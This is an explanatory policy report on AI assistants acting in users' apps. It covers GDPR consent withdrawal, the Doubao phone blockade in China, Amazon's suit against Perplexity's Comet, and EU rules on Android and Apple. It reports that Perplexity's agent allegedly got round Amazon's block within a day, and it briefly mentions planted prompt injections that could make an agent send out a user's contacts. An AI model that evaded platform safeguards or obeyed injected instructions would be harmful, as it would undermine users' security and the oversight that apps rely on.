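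The user may not be able to cancel an order the assistant has placed. European consumer law lets people withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, but not from purchases of food that spoils quickly. Even after a refund, the shop would still have the user's address and a record of the order.

Finishing a task is sometimes better than stopping as soon as the user withdraws permission. Suppose the assistant is moving an appointment between two calendars and has deleted it from the first but not yet added it to the second. Stopping there would lose the appointment. The phone could offer to finish the move or restore the original, and fixed code could do either without the assistant's language model. An assistant can make such repairs less necessary by adding the new entry before deleting the old one, so that an interruption may leave a duplicate but won't lose the appointment.

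An order that gets no reply is harder to handle. As Zhou and Zhang explain, withdrawing permission blocks a second attempt but doesn't reveal whether the first one succeeded. They would keep a record of the request, its unknown outcome and the authority behind it. If Mara switches the assistant back on at 18:20 and repeats her request, without that record it could order the same groceries twice.

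### When withdrawal must be as easy as consent

The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. According to guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a company breaks this rule if it collects consent with a click online but accepts withdrawals only by telephone during business hours. Companies must also tell people, before they consent, that they can withdraw.

The rule on withdrawing consent applies only when a company relies on consent as its legal ground for using personal data. Suppose Mara tapped a button during setup to let the assistant's developer train its model on her conversations. The developer must then make withdrawing about as simple, so it can't hide the option behind several menus. If she withdraws, the developer must stop using her conversations for training, though her withdrawal doesn't make the earlier use unlawful. She can also ask the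 developer to delete the conversations if it has no other legal ground to keep them. Removing their influence from a model already trained on them is much harder than deleting them.

The rule therefore doesn't cover the shop's use of her address for the delivery. It also doesn't cover a company that relies on legitimate interests to process Sam's message, though he can object to the processing. It covers Android's switch for an assistant only if a company treats that setting as Mara's consent. A separate European law requires consent of the same standard before a company reads data from someone's device, unless reading it is strictly necessary to provide a service the person has asked for. That exception would probably cover an assistant that looks up Sam's number to send a message Mara requested, but probably not one that copies all her contacts for later use.

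The principle would be a good design standard even where the law doesn't require it. If one tap on "Always allow" gives an assistant access to the shop, one tap should also end that access, perhaps on the notification that appears while the assistant is working. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes protecting a user's choice to have an assistant operate her accounts, and one condition is that she can end its access. An assistant that kept acting after she withdrew permission would lose that protection, and the platform could refuse it.

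## Can an app refuse an assistant the user has authorised?

Mara decides what her assistant may try to do, but the shop can still log her out, block the order or cancel her account. Companies and courts disagree about when an app may refuse an assistant the user has authorised. Two disputes about this began within a month of each other in late 2025, one over a web browser in the United States and the other over a phone in China.

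### The Doubao phone

The Chinese manufacturer ZTE launched the Nubia M153 on 1 December 2025, at 3,499 yuan (about 495 dollars). The phone came with Doubao, an assistant from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, that could make bookings, place orders and answer messages across many apps after one spoken command. At first only developers and people in the industry could buy the phone, according to Lv, Li and Zheng in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*.

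The assistant worked by screen automation and relied on an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets a program send taps and key presses into any app as though they came from the touchscreen. Phone makers normally reserve it for parts of the operating system. ByteDance had it because ZTE built the assistant into the phone. As Sacks explains, the assistant therefore didn't need the apps it operated to give it access.

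Within days, apps began to refuse the assistant. On 3 December, users reported that WeChat had logged them out when the assistant tried to operate it. WeChat belongs to Tencent, and people in China use it for payments, bookings and shopping as well as chat. The apps of two large banks, Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank, told users to switch the assistant off before continuing. Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and its payment service Alipay also blocked the phone.

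WeChat denied taking any specific action and suggested that users had triggered its existing risk controls. That is plausible, because a control that detects automated taps would flag the assistant even if nobody at Tencent had singled it out, but the effect on users was the same either way.

ByteDance's team replied that INJECT_EVENTS was an ordinary system permission and that the assistant could use it only after the user had agreed. They added that the assistant wouldn't make payments or pass identity checks on the user's behalf. But ByteDance also withdrew the assistant's ability to operate WeChat, and on 5 December it announced limits on the assistant's use of financial apps and some games, and on its automatic collection of rewards that apps give to active users. The computer scientist Pradeep Reddy Varakantham said on Singapore Management University's website that he was surprised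 at how quickly the dispute had become a full blockade.

By March 2026, Sacks reported, ByteDance was exploring partnerships with Lenovo, Vivo and other manufacturers, and no rule prevented them from granting an assistant the same permission. Alipay, meanwhile, had launched a portal, under its own control, through which AI agents could use services such as food delivery.

### Whose permission counts?

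In its answer, ByteDance assumes that the user's permission is enough. Perplexity, the American AI company in the other dispute, also argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. Mara is allowed to open the shop's app, fill a basket and pay. The shop receives the same order and the same money whether she or her assistant taps the button. If the shop could object to the assistant, it would be choosing which tools she may use for something she is entitled to do.

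The opposing view is that the app must also agree. Banks have the strongest case for this, because they detect thieves partly by watching how customers behave, and Sacks reports that they couldn't distinguish the Doubao assistant's actions from the user's own. If a thief's program and Mara's assistant look alike, the bank can't block one without blocking the other. It may also have to refund a stolen payment, even though it never agreed to the assistant.

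Messaging apps can give other people's privacy as a reason to refuse, because Mara can't consent for Sam. A shop can object to the number of requests. Mara might check a price twice a day, but an assistant could check it every minute for each of a million customers, and the shop would pay for the extra servers.

The argument that Mara could do the same by hand is convincing when only the result matters, as with an order for milk, but it fails when the app relies on something only a person can provide. A face scan checks that Mara is present, so an assistant that got past it would defeat its purpose. ByteDance accepted this limit when it left identity checks to the user.

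Amazon, Perplexity's opponent, compares shopping assistants to food delivery apps, which need restaurants' agreement, and to travel agencies that sell airline tickets. The comparison fits an assistant that chooses between shops and influences what millions of people buy. It fits Mara's errand less well, because she has picked the shop and is using her own account, much as if she had sent a friend with a list.

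### What each side stands to gain

Each side accuses the other of protecting its income. Zhou Jingping, chief security officer of the Chinese security firm Knownsec, told Lv and colleagues that phone makers, model developers and app developers are essentially fighting over private data. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the Doubao phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake".

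Taobao and Amazon earn money from ads that an assistant can skip. Amazon's ads bring in 68.6 billion dollars a year, nearly a tenth of its revenue (Herrera, 2026, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*). Perplexity told an appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

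Assistant makers have their own reasons to want access. ByteDance, which makes the assistant Doubao, also owns the shopping business of Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and could send Doubao's users there. Some people in China therefore want competition law to forbid this. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) objected that the company had used its terms to give itself broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for data security.

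A security concern can be valid even if the company raising it has a commercial motive. The banks' warnings are useful evidence because a bank presumably earns little from advertising in its app, so it has less reason than Taobao to invent a danger. Other complaints are mainly about the shop's own sales. In its letter, Amazon also criticised Perplexity's assistant for not offering to add products to an existing delivery. That is a real disadvantage, but customers can decide for themselves whether they mind.

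### Double authorisation in China

Under double authorisation, an assistant needs permission from both the user and the target app. Chinese law already had a related rule for data. In a 2016 dispute between the social network Sina Weibo and the networking app Maimai, a Beijing court held that a company taking users' data through a platform's interface needs the platform's permission as well as the users' consent.

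On the day the Doubao phone went on sale, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, a Chinese standards group, published guidelines on agent security. The guidelines forbid agents to bypass other apps' verification measures by simulating the user's behaviour. Lv and colleagues noted that a mechanism for double authorisation would still take time.

Whether the assistant breaks the rule depends largely on what counts as a verification measure. If the term covers only checks such as passwords and face scans, ByteDance's promise to leave identity checks to the user would largely satisfy the rule. If it also covers software that checks whether a person is tapping the screen, the assistant could break the rule with almost every tap in WeChat.

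Double authorisation is easy to apply to function calls, since an app exposes only the functions its developer has chosen. Applying it to taps would require the phone to have a list of the assistants each app accepts, and an app whose developer had never considered the question would count as refusing. The rule would also let a company with a dominant app admit only its own assistant.

Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University, makes a narrower proposal for standards, possibly binding, that would require Doubao to detect higher-risk actions such as payments and transfers, pause, and return control to the user. Gemini already does something similar at the checkout. This would address much of the banks' concern, because customers would make the transfers themselves.

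However, the assistant would have to recognise the risky step from the screen, which it can't always do. The bank's developers know which button moves money, so their app could demand the hand-over more reliably, if it could tell that an assistant was operating it. Returning control at payments also wouldn't protect Sam's messages. Another Chinese proposal would require chats and photo albums to be processed on the phone instead of in the cloud.

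### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Only the customer's own browser communicates with Amazon.

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products in the Amazon store, according to Ropes & Gray's legal analysis *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to give the assistant a user-agent string (text that identifies a program to a website) that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got round it.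 Amazon sued in November.

In March 2026 district judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues, against Perplexity over its Comet browser. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reported. The order in effect required authorisation from both the user and Amazon, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order later that month and cancelled it on 4 August.

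The Act applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" as a person or company, which excludes the assistant because it is a tool. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they took "access" to mean entering a computer. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's and only received screenshots and sent back instructions, so it was the customer who entered Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

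The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for using an assistant. American courts are supposed to read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour.

Perplexity won this stage of the case, but the court didn't hold that a user's permission overrides the site's refusal. It decided who counts as accessing the computer, and left open what the site may demand of that person. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and reports that they didn't decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

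In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for users. If they are the ones who access the site, Amazon might have claims against them instead. If Mara were American, she could successfully argue that the order was hers and still lose her account for breaking the shop's terms.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the August ruling. The court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the district court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

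### The block on Muse

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before it filed that complaint, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' passwords. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without being able to see them.

The August ruling may protect Muse less than Comet. Because Muse runs in the cloud, its requests to Amazon don't have to come from the user's own device. Ropes & Gray warn that courts may judge such a design differently. Whether an assistant may legally use an online shop could then depend on where its software runs, which matters little to the customer.

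Muse had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada by October. On 25 November, Herrera reported that Amazon and Meta were discussing a deal, with advertising and search results as two of the main issues. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that outside assistants would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". That suggests Amazon would accept some of them if it got enough in return, though it may also insist on changes to how they handle customers' data.

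### A limited right to delegate

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu propose a legal right that lies between these positions. An account holder could authorise an automated proxy to use only the privileges she already has. The proxy would act in her name and have to stop when she withdrew her authorisation. The right wouldn't give the assistant's developer any claim of its own against the platform.

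Their argument for it is economic. The user, the developer and the platform each put in effort that is useful only in this arrangement, such as adapting an assistant to one shop's app, and then bargain over the value created. In the model, each party's share is its Shapley value, the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the three could join.

Suppose the developer's work adds one euro of value. If the platform can shut the assistant out, creating that euro requires the user, the developer and the platform, so each receives about 33 cents. If the user has a right to delegate and the assistant works without the platform's cooperation, the platform contributes nothing to the extra euro, so the user and the developer receive 50 cents each. The platform's veto therefore discourages developers from working on good assistants. Economists call this problem hold-up.

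An unlimited right for users creates a different problem. If an assistant leaks Sam's messages or overloads the shop's servers, part of the harm falls on people other than its developer, so the developer has too little reason to prevent it. Zhang and Xu propose certification. A certified assistant has to show, among other things, that it acts on explicit authorisation, keeps records, respects rate limits and uses as little data as possible. The platform can't refuse a certified assistant merely because it is automated, but may refuse any assistant that fails these requirements. The proposal doesn't give anyone a right to defeat security checks or override access controls.

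The paper's simulations favour certification, but they use assumed values and don't model any real dispute. In the model, user control works better where most of the value comes from the user and her assistant, and platform control works better where privacy and harm to third parties matter most. A grocery shop would therefore have a weaker case for refusing assistants than WeChat would.

### Testing a middle course

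Under a simpler rule, the assistant would always identify itself as an assistant, and the app could refuse only named kinds of action, for stated reasons. To compare this rule with the others, let G be the actions Mara has granted her assistant, M the actions she may take by hand, A the actions the app has approved for assistants, and R the actions it has refused with a valid reason. The sign ∩ means "in both".

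| Rule | What the assistant may do | If the app's developer has stated nothing |
|---|---|---|
| User's permission only | G ∩ M | Allowed |
| Double authorisation | G ∩ M ∩ A | Refused |
| Middle course | (G ∩ M) \ R | Allowed |

The two parts of the middle course depend on each other. If assistants had to identify themselves and apps could refuse them for any reason, every app would have a veto. Perplexity had a practical reason not to identify its assistant, because Amazon intended to block any assistant it recognised. But banks would lose a defence against fraud if apps had to accept assistants they couldn't recognise.

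The identification should come from the phone, since malware could pose as a legitimate assistant. Android creates and manages the virtual display for screen automation, so it could attach a signed statement that an assistant is acting for the account holder. Malware would have no such statement, and a bank could treat unlabelled automation with more suspicion. A cloud assistant such as Muse would need a signature from its developer instead.

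It is harder to decide whether the statement should name the assistant. Without a name, the shop can't block only a rival's product, but it also can't block only an assistant that has just had a data breach. A certificate number could help, if the shop had to report a faulty assistant to the certifier and only the certifier could look up the name. Reporting adds a delay, so a bank would probably need the power to suspend a certificate number immediately and justify it afterwards.

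The middle course gives different answers for different actions:

| Action by Mara's assistant | Reason the app might give | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Order groceries for 54 euros | The assistant skips advertisements | The shop must accept the order |
| Send 30 euros to Sam | The bank can't recognise a thief | The bank may require Mara to make the last tap |
| Copy a year of group chats | The other members haven't agreed | The messaging app may refuse |
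| Collect loyalty points overnight | The reward is for a person's attention | The app may refuse |
| Check one price every second | The requests overload the server | The shop may set a limit for all assistants |

The grocery order is the contested case because the shop loses advertising revenue. Varakantham expects that apps and assistants can coexist only with trade-offs such as paid interfaces and shared revenue. A fee would fit the middle course if the shop charged every assistant the same amount and Mara saw it before she ordered. But a fee of 20 euros on a 54-euro basket would keep assistants out as effectively as a block. The shop could also show assistants higher prices or poorer search results. The rule would have to treat these practices, and such a high fee, as refusals that need a valid reason.

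Companies will sometimes present commercial reasons as security reasons. One test is whether the company lets its own assistant do the same thing. Amazon has a shopping assistant, Rufus, so an objection from Amazon to automated ordering in general would be hard to accept, but an objection to storing customers' passwords could still be valid. Another test is whether a milder measure would work. For example, a bank could ask the customer to make the final tap instead of blocking the assistant from the whole app.

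An independent body would have to apply these tests, and none exists for most apps. The European Union's interoperability duties for Android apply to Google, so they wouldn't by themselves require Mara's shop to accept her assistant.

The assistant also has to respect a valid refusal on every route. If the bank's app rejects a transfer requested by function call and gives "customer must confirm" as its reason, the assistant shouldn't try the same transfer by tapping. The decision point on the phone can record the refusal, deny the other routes and open the bank's app at the right page for Mara to finish the transfer herself.

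## Who should control the decision point?

The decision point on Mara's phone can stop a purchase, ask for her fingerprint or keep an assistant out of an app. Whoever controls it could also use it against a competitor. Suppose it requires one confirmation when Gemini places her weekly grocery order and three when a rival assistant does. Over a year she would confirm 52 times with Gemini and 156 times with the rival, and she might switch to Gemini without learning why the rival needed more confirmations.

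### Four candidates

| Controller | Information it has | What it can enforce | Its interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the operating system | Function calls and simulated taps on the phone, but not work in the cloud | Anything that passes through the phone | A reputation for security, and the success of its own assistant |
| Maker of the assistant | The user's request, the plan and its own cloud agents | Its own assistant's proposals | Finished tasks and few interruptions |
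| Developer of the target app | The exact price, payee or recipient in that app | Actions in the app and on its servers, by any route | Sales, advertising and fewer losses from fraud |
| Independent supplier chosen by the user | Whatever the operating system passes on | Nothing, unless the operating system carries out its answers | Keeping the customer, or pleasing whoever else pays |

The maker of the operating system is in the best position to enforce a decision. Android could track Mara's spending across several shops, which no single shop could do. In a May submission to the European Commission, Apple (2026) called the operating system "the only layer capable of enforcing system-wide safeguards". That is right for actions on the phone, but not for an order that goes from one cloud service to another. Being able to enforce the rules also doesn't mean a company should write them. Apple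 argues that operating system makers, unlike app developers, have an incentive to look after users, but Apple and Google also have their own assistants to promote.

The assistant's maker knows the most about an action's purpose because it has Mara's request and the record of what its cloud agents did. But an attacker who breaks into that company may disable the assistant's check along with the assistant. And if Mara uses two assistants with separate checks, each could spend her 60 euros.

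The shop's app has the correct price, and only the shop can refuse an order at the moment the price changes. But the shop profits from the order and doesn't know what Mara has spent elsewhere. A bank is a better judge of transfers because it may have to refund a stolen payment.

An independent supplier has no assistant or groceries to sell. It could apply one set of rules to every assistant Mara uses, and she could keep them when she changes phones. But companies that sell protection can have conflicts of interest too. In 2024 the antivirus company Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million after the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of selling customers' browsing data while promising to protect them from tracking.

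Control of the decision point can be split among companies. One could enforce its decisions, another could write the rules, and a third could decide which assistants may connect to the phone. The dispute in Europe has mostly been about which assistants may connect.

### What the Commission decided about Android

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the European Union's law for very large platforms, called gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies the same access to its operating system's features as its own services have, free of charge. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission specified what Google must do for rival AI services on Android. The decision is binding, but courts can review it, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

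The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sorts 11 features into four groups. For five of the features, Google may set conditions that an assistant has to meet first.

| Purpose | Features Google must open | Where Google may set conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Long press on the home button; wake word | Neither |
| Understanding the situation | Central access to apps' stored data; context-aware suggestions; live microphone, camera and screen data | The first two |
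| Acting | Function calls; screen automation; system settings | All three |
| Using the phone's resources | Google's on-device models; the rival's own on-device models; running in the background | None |

Mara could then download a rival assistant and let it fill her basket by function call or by tapping. Android today reserves these methods for a few approved or preloaded assistants. The user must consent to an assistant's access, but Google may not make the rival's settings needlessly cumbersome, add extra friction or require the rival to be the phone's default assistant. Google would therefore find it hard to defend asking the user three questions for a rival where Gemini needs one. The rules also cover Android phones from other manufacturers, who can't customise the features so that rivals can't use them effectively.

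The last column doesn't include live microphone, camera and screen data, although a continuous recording of Mara's screen could expose more than a single function call would. The Commission requires the same user consent and awareness for rivals as for Google, but lists no certification for access to this live data.

The decision doesn't settle whether apps may refuse assistants. For function calls, rivals get only the tasks that both the app and the user have made available. For screen automation, the Commission's explanation mentions the user's consent but not the app's.

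Google must publish draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment may take up to four weeks. Google has to open most features in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest, so a developer who wants to be ready on that day should apply by about 4 July. Google has until 1 August 2028 to support listening for several assistants' wake words at once.

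All this changes who may propose actions on an Android phone. Android will still decide on each action and enforce its decisions, and the Commission's list does not give Mara the right to replace Android's decision point with another company's.

### Certification and suspension

The conditions for the five features must be objective and non-discriminatory. They may concern privacy, security and integrity, but Google may not add commercial requirements. Google and independent third parties will certify assistants.

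It is less clear how independent the outside certifiers will be. In *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a Wolters Kluwer commentary on the published measures, Alba Ribera Martínez reports that Google approves the certifiers, can revoke a certification, and appoints the body that hears appeals against these decisions. The criteria are also broad. For example, an assistant has to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and its developer has to keep up with new vulnerabilities. Ribera Martínez objects that nobody can test whether an assistant meets such criteria the way they can test whether an interface works, so certification gives Google back some choice over who competes with it.

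Suppose a small company's assistant resists 97% of the prompt injections in a public test. The phrase "adequately hardened" doesn't define a passing score, so Google could set it at 98%, and a certifier that depends on Google's approval might not object. Putting Gemini through the same test and publishing both results would make an unfair passing score much easier to spot.

The commentary also finds a contradiction with the Commission's March 2025 decision on connecting watches and headphones to iPhones, which stated that who benefits from Article 6(7) "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". Ribera Martínez thinks the more likely explanation is that the Commission regards AI agents as riskier than such devices. That seems a fair distinction, since an AI agent, unlike a pair of headphones, could follow instructions hidden in a coffee page and send out Mara's contacts.

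Some condition beyond the user's consent is hard to avoid. Apple complained that the April draft of the measures relied on consent alone and assumed that people can manage many overlapping permissions. Apple has a commercial interest in making this complaint, but Yan's experiment on prompts supports it. The stronger part of the criticism is therefore about who applies the conditions.

Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant's access to the five features if Google has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that can cause users immediate harm. Wolters Kluwer's commentary points out that the measures don't set a legal standard for this evidence. It compares the suspension power to Play Protect, Android's malware scanner, which has sometimes flagged harmless apps.

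If Google suspended Mara's assistant, it could still answer her but could no longer fill her basket or message Sam. After a real data breach, she would want the suspension within minutes. After a false alarm, a small developer could lose most of its customers before an appeal ended. Google could be allowed to suspend an assistant immediately, with the suspension lapsing after a few days unless a body that Google hadn't appointed reviewed the evidence and confirmed the decision.

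Rivals will also have less material for complaints than they would have had under the draft. In April the Commission wanted Google to provide a non-confidential version of every progress report for publication. Under the final measures, Google must do this automatically only for the last report on each feature, and the Commission has to ask for non-confidential versions of the others.

### Apple's Trusted System Agent

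Apple has proposed a different arrangement, in which rival assistants never get direct access to the phone's data and apps. *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (Apple, 8 June 2026) calls it the Trusted System Agent and describes it as an intermediary through which other assistants could safely use the same features as Siri AI. Apple's May submission on Android appears to describe the same idea in slightly more detail. A rival assistant would send requests to the operating system's AI agent, which would carry out authorised operations within system protections and the user's expressed intent. Rivals would get equivalent on-screen elements and equivalent ways for users to start them.

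For Mara's errand, a rival assistant might have Apple's agent tell Sam that the groceries have arrived. The agent would look up his number and send the message without giving the rival Mara's four hundred contacts. This is an advantage over giving the rival the address book and checking afterwards how the rival used it. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reported that Apple's proposal would limit the data assistants could access.

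But the rival would then depend on how well Apple's agent worked. If the agent misunderstood "last week's groceries", Mara would probably blame the assistant she had spoken to. Apple called the agent "AI-native" in its May text, which suggests that a language model would interpret the requests, and planted text could mislead that model too. It's unclear from the June announcement whether Siri AI itself would have to go through the agent. If it didn't, Apple could impose limits on its competitors that didn't apply to its own assistant.

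Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU at once and introduce the agent gradually over 18 months. Apple says, "The European Commission said no." But according to the Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, Apple made no concrete proposal that would comply with the DMA and asked for an exemption of at least 18 months, which the law doesn't allow. The Commission says that nothing in the DMA forbids Apple from launching Siri AI, so withholding it was Apple's own choice. According to Newsday, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said an exemption would have denied other AI agents "an equal chance to be chosen by iPhone users".

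The two accounts differ less than they seem to. With a gradual introduction over 18 months, Siri AI would have had features that rivals lacked for up to that long. If Apple had started in September 2026, the last of these features might have reached competitors in March 2028, seven months after most of Android's are due.

Apple and a European Commission official disagree about how detailed Apple's proposal was. Gruber (2026) quotes a 1 July *Financial Times* report that Apple first proposed the idea in November, had not yet built it, and wanted assurances from the EU before starting. The official told the newspaper that Apple had offered only a general concept. Gruber, who takes Apple's side, replies that Apple had called its proposal detailed on the record, while the official was anonymous. He also thinks it unreasonable to expect Apple to work for up to two years on a system for the EU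 alone without knowing whether it would be accepted. Pixel Envy's *Apple's 'Trusted System Agent' Proposal Has Not Actually Been Built* is more critical of both sides, because the DMA has been in effect for nearly four years. In the same *Financial Times* report, the official said that Google's changes to Android had led to a formal consultation on how to comply.

An agent that hasn't been built is hard to assess. Apple could publish a specification and a test version that covers a few functions, such as sending a message and reading a calendar, and let rivals try it. The Commission could then say which parts fall short without approving the whole agent in advance.

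The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, held talks at the end of June that the Commission called constructive (Reuters, *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook*), but the talks had not led to a launch by autumn. In mid-August Apple was still blaming the DMA, and *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) compares Apple's account with the Commission's published answer. In late October Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish to Siri AI, but EU users were still left out (AppleInsider, *Siri AI expands to five more languages*, 2026). The block applies to iPhones and iPads (Nicolas, *Siri AI*, 2026). Apple had said in June that Siri AI would come to Macs in the EU, so Mara might be able to use it at her desk but not on an iPhone in the shop.

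### Execution finality

One attempt to satisfy both sides is an Internet-Draft by Das (2026), in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving AI Interoperability under Article 6(7)*, which works out in detail how an assistant could request an action without having the authority to make it happen. Das calls the approach execution finality. With Mara's order, it would run as follows:

1. The assistant submits a "candidate act", here an order for eleven items at 54.00 euros. The order has no effect yet.
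2. A protected part of the phone checks who is asking, what the act would do and where, whether Mara authorised it, and whether she has since withdrawn permission.
3. If the checks succeed, the phone creates an authority for this order only. The authority is "non-bearer", which means that a program can't use it merely by getting hold of a copy.
4. At the "finality sink", the first point at which the order could take effect outside the phone, a second check compares the actual order with the approved one and confirms that the authority is still current and unused.

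If the price changes or Mara switches the assistant off after step 3, the phone doesn't send the order. Muruaga's fingerprints and the custodian in SUDP already tie an approval to one exact action. Das puts the last check at the exit and has it cover revocation too, so a rival assistant could propose any action Siri can but couldn't complete one alone.

This proposal is the work of one person, Das, who describes himself as an independent inventor. The September version runs to more than 140 pages and has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force. Das has published working code that rejects replayed, altered, revoked and stolen authorities, but only in a virtual test environment. His figures for speed and battery use are mostly estimates. He also concedes that some older ways of accessing apps may be unsuitable unless the phone can apply the same final check to them. Taps are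 an obvious difficulty because the phone often has to infer their effect.

Das's design removes only part of the conflict between Apple and the Commission, though he writes that both are right and that it removes the conflict. Apple could no longer argue that opening a feature means handing over unlimited power. But the platform still controls the checks in step 2, which include "other applicable policy predicates". If Apple wrote those, it could still refuse a rival's orders one at a time.

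### Could the user choose the decision point?

Android already lets users choose an app to screen incoming calls. It asks the app about each call and carries out the answer. On work phones, Android also enforces an employer's policy, which usually comes through management software from another company. Similarly, a company Mara chooses could run her decision point, and Android could enforce its answers. Android would have to handle failures differently, because a call goes through if the screening app doesn't reply within five seconds, whereas an order should wait or fail if the decision point has crashed.

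A component that judges every action has to be trustworthy, because it receives recipients, prices and message texts from all of Mara's apps. That makes it a better target for thieves than any single assistant. Criminals have long disguised malware as security software, and Mara can't inspect the code herself, so somebody has to vouch for the component before Android lets it judge actions. If only Google can vouch for components, Google decides who may supervise its own assistant.

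The amount of trust needed depends on what the supplier provides.

| What the supplier provides | What it learns about Mara | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A list of rules that Android applies | Nothing | It can only use conditions that Android supports |
| A program that runs on the phone without network access | Nothing, if Android keeps the program isolated | It needs memory and can't use a large cloud model |
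| A cloud service that judges each action | Every action it judges | A breach exposes all of them |

The first arrangement is the most practical. Apple has used it for years with ad blockers in its browser, Safari. The blocker supplies a list of rules, and Safari applies them without revealing to the blocker which pages the user visits. A rule list needs far less vetting than a program, because the worst it can do is allow or refuse the wrong actions.

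Android could limit even that harm by accepting only answers that make its own rules stricter. If O is the set of actions Android allows and C the set that Mara's chosen rules allow, the phone would carry out only

O ∩ C.

A malicious rule list could then block her groceries, but it couldn't authorise sending her contacts to a stranger. However, Mara's supplier couldn't overrule Google. If Android unfairly refused a rival's order, the order would be missing from O and no choice of C could restore it. This kind of chosen decision point protects Mara from careless assistants, including Gemini, but she has to rely on the law for protection against favouritism by the maker of the operating system.

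That law doesn't clearly help the supplier either. Article 6(7) gives rivals access to the features that a gatekeeper's own services use, so a company asking for a veto over other assistants' actions would probably have to show that one of Google's services already has such a veto. The Commission's decision has a separate process through which services other than AI assistants can request access to screen automation, but using screen automation is different from supervising how other assistants use it.

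### Open rules, inspectable code and appeals

For Mara to change suppliers, the rules need a format that more than one company can read. Hers might look like this:

```
allow  order    at SHOP   if spent + total <= 60.00 EUR   then ask user
allow  message  to SAM    if messages sent = 0
deny   everything else
```

XACML showed two decades ago that companies can agree on a common language for such rules, but agreeing on what the words mean is harder. If the groceries cost 54 euros and delivery costs 7, one phone might count only the groceries and allow the order, while another includes delivery, gets 61 euros and refuses it. An open format therefore needs shared definitions and a set of test cases with the right answers. Different phones' decisions could then be compared on those cases, much as Shaw compared the decisions of four checkpoints.

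Whoever owns the format can also restrict which rules can be written. When Google moved Chrome's extensions to a system in which the browser applies the blocking rules, ad-blocker developers complained that some of their filters no longer worked. A standards body that includes assistant makers, app developers and consumer groups would be a safer owner than Google or Apple alone, though probably a slower one.

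Publishing the decision point's code would let researchers look for rules that favour one assistant. Much of Android's code is already public, but Google would also have to publish its list of assistants that may use function calls. The phone should be able to prove that it runs the published code, for example with a signed statement from its security chip. If a language model takes part in the decision, reading the code reveals little. Researchers can instead submit the same 1,000 requests twice, changing only the assistant's name. If both assistants have the same grants and certificates, any difference in the answers needs an explanation.

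Appeals have to fit the person affected. If the phone wrongly refuses Mara's grocery order, she can place the order herself, and a clear reason on the screen will usually be enough. If it wrongly refuses the same kind of order for thousands of people, the supplier of the rules needs a way to receive complaints and correct the rule. A developer whose assistant fails or loses certification has no such workaround, and needs written reasons, a deadline in days rather than months, and a reviewer whose appointment doesn't depend on the company that sells the competing assistant.
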